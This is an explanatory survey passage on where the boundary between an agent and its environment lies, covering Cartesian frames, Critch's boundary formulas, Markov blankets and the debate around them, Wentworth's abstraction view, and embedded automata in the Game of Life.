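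Garrabrant usually prefers factoring, because the world does not come divided into the right objects. Physics gives a usable division for an animal or a country, whose atoms one could more or less list, but it helps much less with a gene, a meme or an algorithm. A gene has copies in many bodies, and one algorithm can run on several machines at once. A physical organism raises the same difficulty when something in its environment predicts it, as the predictors in decision theory do. Garrabrant expects "informational organisms" such as genes, memes and algorithms to become more powerful relative to physical ones.

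Another argument is that anyone who starts from a list of objects has already done half the work of drawing boundaries, because dividing the world into atoms is a similar task. Garrabrant admits that this argument is weaker than it sounds, because the two divisions are of different types. Garrabrant had also hoped to find one true factorization beneath all the others, but by 2022 no longer expected to.

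Critch, whose own definition of a boundary uses Markov blankets, accepted the distinction but objected to the words. Garrabrant had reserved "boundary" for sorting objects. Critch wanted the word to cover social boundaries too, which seldom follow the division of matter into particles. He proposed "partition" for sorting objects and "factorization" for factoring states, with a boundary as a separate component B between the inside V and the outside E:

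Ω = V × B × E

Critch also suggested renaming Cartesian frames "Cartesian factorizations". Garrabrant agreed with him about the terminology but saw little benefit in a new name. The new name would also have been slightly inaccurate. In a true factorization, knowing the world is enough to tell which option the agent took. This isn't so in the four-row umbrella matrix, where eight pairs of options and environments produce only four worlds.

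Garrabrant also describes "thick" boundaries, which belong to the inside and the outside at once. The two sides then have to agree about the part they share, so their states can't be combined freely, and Ω is no longer A × E. Instead,

Ω = Σ(f) (A|f) × (E|f)

where f runs over the possible states of the shared part, and A|f and E|f are the states of each side that agree with f. Once f is fixed, every remaining state of the inside is compatible with every remaining state of the outside. Markov blankets express a similar idea with probabilities in place of possibilities.

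### Free choice as a starting point

The theory of Cartesian frames takes as given the set of worlds, the two sets of options and the function that combines them, and derives control, observation, subagents and a kind of time from them. It assumes that the agent can choose freely among its options, so, as Shah notes, it does not apply directly to deterministic physical laws. Shah also describes the theory as a way of thinking about agency and warns readers not to expect a method for finding agents inside a neural network.

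A deterministic universe with a fixed starting state has only one history, so to build a matrix with two rows, someone has to specify the agent's other option and the world it would lead to. In the five-and-ten problem, this means adding a row for the $10 and filling in its payoff, which is what the formal reasoners could not work out. Garrabrant says that a factorization into agent and environment "gives us all our counterfactuals", and whoever supplies the frame has already made that division.

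Frames can also describe things that nobody regards as agents. Shah builds one in which the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight while the ice sheets either melt or don't. By trapping sunlight, the atmosphere can ensure that the climate is at least neutral. Shah says the example is deliberately unnatural, but the definitions still apply. They apply equally well if we swap the agent and the environment, which only exchanges the rows and the columns.

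This is a serious limitation if the theory is meant to detect agents, but Garrabrant has a different aim. A commenter on *Boundaries vs Frames* described that aim as finding a vocabulary for studying agency, whereas Critch is looking for a necessary condition for being an agent. Another commenter added that a theory of agents should not apply to a system in thermal equilibrium, but a general vocabulary should be able to describe one.

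### Is agency itself relative?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that whether a system has agency at all depends on the observer's commitments. They adopt a definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, pursues a goal and adapts its behavior to its inputs. They argue that each condition requires a prior choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame, which is a broader notion than a Cartesian frame.

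In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person holding a stick may use it to feel the way or to push things, and the stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables a causal model includes. Goals are too easy to ascribe, since even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C could be said to have the goal of doing so. Whether a system adapts can also be unclear, because a fixed rule that maps inputs to outputs responds to its inputs but never changes.

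Abel and colleagues base their treatment of the boundary partly on Jiang's *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019). Jiang considers a program that learns to play a video game from a shrunken copy of the screen. We can count the step that shrinks the image as part of the environment or as part of the agent. The program runs identically either way, but the function that gives the best achievable score from each situation generally differs, because the agent receives the shrunken image in the first case and the full image in the second.

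The optimal policy can change too. Suppose a game ends with a prize that the player wins with probability p, and earlier moves can raise p from one half toward 1. Jiang replaces this lottery with a random transition to one of two states, each with a different winning move. A player who can see which state has come up always wins, so it has no reason to raise p. A player who can't tell the states apart has to guess, so it should still raise p. The second player may therefore learn nothing useful from watching the first play optimally.

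Jiang also lists what stays the same wherever a theorist draws the boundary, namely the behavior of many learning algorithms and the average score of any fixed policy from the start of the game. The result shows that what counts as optimal depends on the boundary, but Abel and colleagues need to show that whether something is an agent does too. They grant that a new boundary may pick out a different agent, and their case also rests on the other three conditions. Their argument is philosophical, with no formal definition of a reference frame and no proof. They call the choices arbitrary, but leave open whether some principle could select among them. One candidate is to prefer the frame that best predicts or explains the system, an idea they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. If that worked, agency would still be relative to a frame, but the choice of frame would no longer be arbitrary.

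Engineers build a boundary into agents made from language models. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes this boundary as a line between the model, which produces text, and the runtime, the software that turns the text into actions. In a typical system, the runtime determines which tools exist, what the system remembers between steps and when it stops. The model gets this information only through the text it receives, so small changes in the format of that text can change what the whole system does. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of such runtimes, uses the same division to explain how a new runtime can improve an agent whose model stays the same. One could count the model alone as the agent, with the runtime as part of its environment, or count both together. The line can also weaken while the interface stays in place, because models trained on long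 sequences of tool use learn for themselves when to call a tool, how to recover from an error and when to stop.

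## Markov blankets: the boundary as a statistical separation

In a Cartesian frame, the division between agent and environment is given. Researchers who use Markov blankets hope to find it by examining which variables carry information about which others.

### A burglar alarm

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 as a tool for reasoning about networks of uncertain variables. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, explain them with a version of Pearl's own example. A house alarm goes off when it detects motion, which a burglar or a neighbor's cat might cause. A power surge can also set it off. Two neighbors, Gloria and John, phone the owner when they hear the alarm, but John has tinnitus and sometimes calls when nothing has rung. Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect:

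burglar → motion ← cat
motion → alarm ← power surge
alarm → Gloria calls
alarm → John calls ← tinnitus

The Markov blanket of a variable is the smallest set of other variables that, once known, makes all the rest useless for predicting it. In a graph like this one, it consists of the variable's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects, which are called co-parents:

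blanket(John calls) = {alarm, tinnitus}
blanket(motion) = {burglar, cat, alarm, power surge}

If the owner knows whether the alarm rang and how bad John's tinnitus is, finding out about a burglar doesn't help predict whether John will call. The power surge is in motion's Markov blanket even though surges and motion are unrelated, because once the alarm has rung, a surge would explain it and make motion less likely.

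### Blankets around organisms

The neuroscientist Karl Friston uses Markov blankets to mark off organisms from their surroundings. In his theory of active inference, an organism's only data come from its senses. It has a model of what causes those data, and it minimizes "free energy", an upper limit on how surprising the data are under the model. It can do this through perception, by revising its beliefs, or through action, by changing the world so that the data fit its expectations. Internal states belong to the organism and external states to the world around it. The blanket between them consists of sensory states, which carry influence inward, and active states, which carry it outward.

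In 2013 Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of particles that moved through a thick fluid and affected one another at short range. The particles settled into a blob. Friston graphed which particles affected which electrochemically and labeled the eight most densely connected ones as internal. Their Markov blanket consisted of the particles outside this group that affected them, were affected by them, or affected the same particles they did. The blanket formed a shell around the internal particles, much like a cell membrane.

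Bruineberg and colleagues do not find the shell surprising, since the particles were crowded together and affected only their near neighbors. They also point out that the graph leaves out the simulation's Newtonian forces, and that Friston gives no reason for this. A more basic problem is that Friston had to choose the internal particles before he could identify their blanket. Every variable in a graph has a blanket, so a different choice gives a different inside. In the alarm network, for example, the motion and John's call each have a blanket, but nothing in the network makes either one the organism.

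Bruineberg and colleagues object mainly that Friston and his followers treat a tool for inference as a physical border. They call the tool a "Pearl blanket" and the supposed border a "Friston blanket". A Pearl blanket belongs to a model, and the right amount of detail in a model depends on what the modeler wants to know. For example, adding John's phone battery to the alarm network would change the blanket around his call. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy writes that an agent disappears when its blanket breaks down, which makes sense for a membrane but not for a set of variables in a model. Bruineberg and colleagues accept that Friston blankets might be useful in philosophy, but only with extra premises that don't follow from the mathematics.

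One of their examples is the knee-jerk reflex. In their model, a doctor's hammer and the patient's brain both act on neurons in the spine, which move the leg. Someone else could also move the leg by kicking it. If the spinal neurons are the internal state, that kick is a co-parent of the leg's movement and so becomes part of the boundary. Rainer Spiegel, a physician, objected in a published commentary that the real reflex crosses a single synapse and doesn't involve the patient's intentions. The odd boundary disappears once the model leaves out the unnecessary variables. But Spiegel accepted the general criticism, because a fuller medical model would bring odd boundaries back. In both cases, the boundary moves because the modeler has changed which variables are included.

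*The Emperor Is Naked* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) responds to the article's 35 commentaries together. In one of these commentaries, the philosopher Mark Sprevak rejects the demand for a single correct boundary. Agents sit inside one another and overlap. A cell, a brain region, a person and a nation can all count as agents, so anyone looking for a boundary must first say what sort of agent they mean. Sprevak argues that the extra assumptions this requires are not arbitrary and don't make the boundary a mere convenience. If he is right, Markov blankets might help us find agents of a given kind, but we could not use them to decide which kind to look for.

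### Critch's definition

Critch wanted a definition of boundaries that would work in decision theory. He found Friston's writings unclear about what counts as a decision or an action, so he started again from Pearl's causal graphs. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, he starts from the same inside V, boundary B and outside E as in his reply to Garrabrant, but divides the boundary into two parts, A and P:

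W = V × A × P × E

In Critch's model, a living system has viscera V and an environment E. The viscera mainly control the active boundary A, and the environment mainly controls the passive boundary P. These components can be abstract features of the world and need not occupy separate regions of space. Time advances in steps, and each state of the world depends only on the previous one.

A perfect boundary would let the environment affect the system only through P, and let the viscera affect the outside only through A. Real boundaries leak, so Critch measures the leaks in bits. He uses conditional mutual information, I(X ; Y | Z), which is the amount that learning Y reduces uncertainty about X for someone who already knows Z. With primes for the next time step, the two leaks are

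infiltration = Agg I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)
exfiltration = Agg I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E)

where Agg combines the values from all time steps, for example by taking their average or their maximum.

Suppose E is a fair coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1 and independent of V, A and P, and suppose A never changes. Before anyone sees V′, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about E. The infiltration in this step is 1 bit minus whatever uncertainty remains after seeing V′:

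| How V′ is set | Uncertainty left about E | Infiltration | Best success rate at predicting V′ without seeing E |
|---|---|---|---|
| V′ copies E | 0 bits | 1 bit | 50% |
| V′ copies E, but the copy is flipped 10% of the time | about 0.47 bits | about 0.53 bits | 50% |
| V′ copies P | 1 bit | 0 bits | 100% |

The 0.47 in the second row is the uncertainty in a 10% chance of error, −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9. In the last row, the environment can still affect the viscera by setting P in one step, because P sets V in the next. A system with no infiltration can therefore sense its surroundings, as long as everything it senses comes through P.

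The last column is relevant to what Critch calls a decision rule, which takes V, A and P and returns probabilities for V′ and A′. If such a rule is exact, the probabilities of V′ and A′ depend only on V, A and P. Learning E would then tell us nothing more about V′ and A′, so infiltration must be zero. If infiltration is above zero, the same V, A and P must sometimes lead to different probabilities in different environments, and one rule can't match them all. Critch suggests measuring a rule's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. By this measure, the infiltration in a step equals the average error of the best possible rule. The error measures only how well the rule describes the system, so a system that makes bad decisions can still have an exact rule.

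In Critch's definition, a living system also has to make decisions that keep its rule accurate in the future, so it helps maintain its own boundary. Its survival also depends on its surroundings, for which a "situation rule" predicts P′ and E′ from A, P and E. The situation rule can be exact only if exfiltration is zero, but the system survives as long as neither its own rule nor the situation rule fails too badly. Some crossings do no harm, as when two single-celled paramecia exchange DNA. Each opens its boundary to the other, but neither boundary is violated if both open in accordance with their own decision rules. Unlike Friston, Critch thinks many organisms settle for what is good enough instead of minimizing anything, and that they persist because they tend to keep themselves working as decision-makers.

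Critch's formulas can score a proposed split of the world, but someone has to propose it. A low score doesn't show that a split is good, because counting the whole world as viscera gives zero infiltration. The scores also depend on the probabilities of different histories. In a deterministic world with a known starting state, E is never uncertain, so every split has zero infiltration and zero exfiltration. Similarly, so little happens to a simulated creature drifting through an otherwise empty world that many bad boundaries look good. To rule them out, we would have to include histories in which, say, something shoots at the creature, and decide which of those histories are realistic. One suggested remedy is to start with a causal model of the stable mechanisms in the creature's world and test the creature's boundary by intervening on them.

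### Agents that move

Sam Eisenstat found a different problem with using blankets as agent boundaries, and Demski published the argument in 2023. A blanket is usually defined as a fixed set of nodes in a graph. In a graph of the physical world, the nodes stand for places at particular times, such as the kitchen at noon. Suppose Emmy will be in the kitchen at noon if the phone rings and in the garden if it doesn't. A blanket that encloses both places at noon contains much that isn't Emmy, and one that encloses only one of them will sometimes miss her. The problem would not arise if she stayed still or moved on a fixed schedule, but almost everything people call an agent changes course in response to what it senses.

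Finding out where Emmy went does not help, because a blanket depends on the probabilities in a model before anyone learns the values of its variables. Once we know every value, there is nothing left to predict, and any set of nodes is trivially a blanket. We could instead build a graph with a node for "Emmy at noon", wherever she is. We could easily draw a blanket around that node, but we would have to find Emmy before we could build the graph.

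John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, replied that this definition of a blanket is too narrow. A blanket can be any random variable that makes the inside independent of the outside, including one calculated from many nodes at once. Such a variable could include the temperature and light at the surface of Emmy's skin, so it would depend on conditions in the kitchen in some histories and in the garden in others. Demski agreed and added a note to the post saying that the argument had needlessly assumed that a blanket must fit neatly onto a causal model. Critch's four components can be variables of this kind, since he doesn't tie them to fixed places.

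By the end of the discussion, Wentworth still thought the simplest version of the theory was missing an account of where the agent is, because we can't pick the right variable without some way to locate Emmy's skin. Demski disagreed, since someone could know that the conditions at her skin form a blanket without knowing where her skin is.

After talking to Eisenstat, Demski raised his own concern about causation. In a causal graph, arrows show what flows into and out of a set of nodes, but a variable calculated from the whole state of the world has no arrows of its own. Critch needs those arrows to tell perceptions from actions. Another participant suggested building a second, higher-level causal model in which every change to a variable corresponds to some physical change. This could restore the arrows, but someone would first have to find the higher-level variables.

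### The boundary as an abstraction

Wentworth's own account of the Cartesian boundary also begins with a higher-level model. On this view, the line between agent and environment doesn't exist in a detailed physical description and appears only when we zoom out. Two distant stars, for example, are both full of churning plasma, but the finer details are lost over the distance between them, so each star affects the other almost entirely through its total mass, momentum and center-of-mass position.

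The same thing happens when a laptop runs a short program that sets x to 12 and prints 5x + 3. The user sees 63 on the screen but can't detect the voltages in the transistors. Wentworth defines the laptop's output as the information about it that matters to things far away, and its input as the information about those things that matters to the laptop. An agent's outputs are its actions, and its inputs are its observations. If anything else about the laptop is detectable from outside, programmers say the abstraction leaks.

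One advantage of this account is that the exact position of the boundary matters little for inputs. The eye, its light-sensitive cells and the optic nerve all carry much the same information about distant objects, so we can draw the boundary at any of them. The account also implies that an agent can be wrong about its own inputs, because they are facts about the distant environment and the signals that reach the agent may be noisy.

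We still have to choose which system to summarize and what distance counts as far. Stars have summaries too, so having one does not make something an agent. Emmy's body heat might also count as an output. Wentworth has elsewhere suggested a stricter test, under which an agent's outputs are whatever it assumes it controls when it plans. This would exclude the heat, and it could include a car while Emmy is driving it. But to apply the test, we would already need to know how she plans.

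### An agent inside a computation

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) places the agent and its environment in a single computation. Its example of a suitable environment is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells that can carry out any computation. Each cell's next color depends only on its own color and those of its eight neighbors. The paper defines the boundary of a group of cells as the other cells needed to predict what the group does next. For a single cell, the boundary contains 8 cells when predicting one step ahead and 24 when predicting two.

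An agent in this world is an embedded automaton. It has input cells X, output cells Y and internal cells Θ, and it follows two rules:

θ′ = u(x, θ)
y = π(x, θ)

Here x, y and θ are the current contents of the three groups. The first rule updates the internal state and the second produces the output. Each step of the automaton can take k steps of the grid. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the boundary of the internal cells over k steps is exactly X, the automaton is equivalent to a standard reinforcement learning agent, which has a memory, receives observations and acts on an environment it can only partly see. The dualistic picture then accurately describes one part of a larger computation. In Critch's terms, nothing infiltrates the internal state, because the inputs and the current internal state completely determine the next internal state.

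As with blankets, though, this doesn't determine which cells are the agent, because every finite group of cells has a boundary, even a patch that stays blank forever. The groups are also fixed in place, so Eisenstat's objection applies to them. A glider, a small pattern that moves diagonally across the grid, soon leaves any fixed group of cells.

The theory does show how being part of the world limits an agent. An automaton with ten internal cells has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 internal states. If its input stays the same, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and then repeat itself, so it can't produce a pattern with a longer cycle. More cells would raise this limit, but any automaton has only finitely many, while the grid has no such limit. The automaton also can't sense or change the world in its finest detail, because its inputs and outputs take up space and the grid may change several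 times before it completes a step.

Its size limits how well it can adapt, too. Lewandowski and colleagues measure adaptation by a quantity they call interactivity:

interactivity = K(future behavior) − K(future behavior | past behavior)

K is the length of the shortest program that produces the behavior, and in the second term the program can use the record of past behavior. Interactivity is high when an agent's future behavior is complex but its past makes that behavior predictable. They prove that an automaton's maximum interactivity depends on its capacity, which is limited by the size of its internal state. They also show that an agent trying to maximize interactivity does worse if it ever stops learning.
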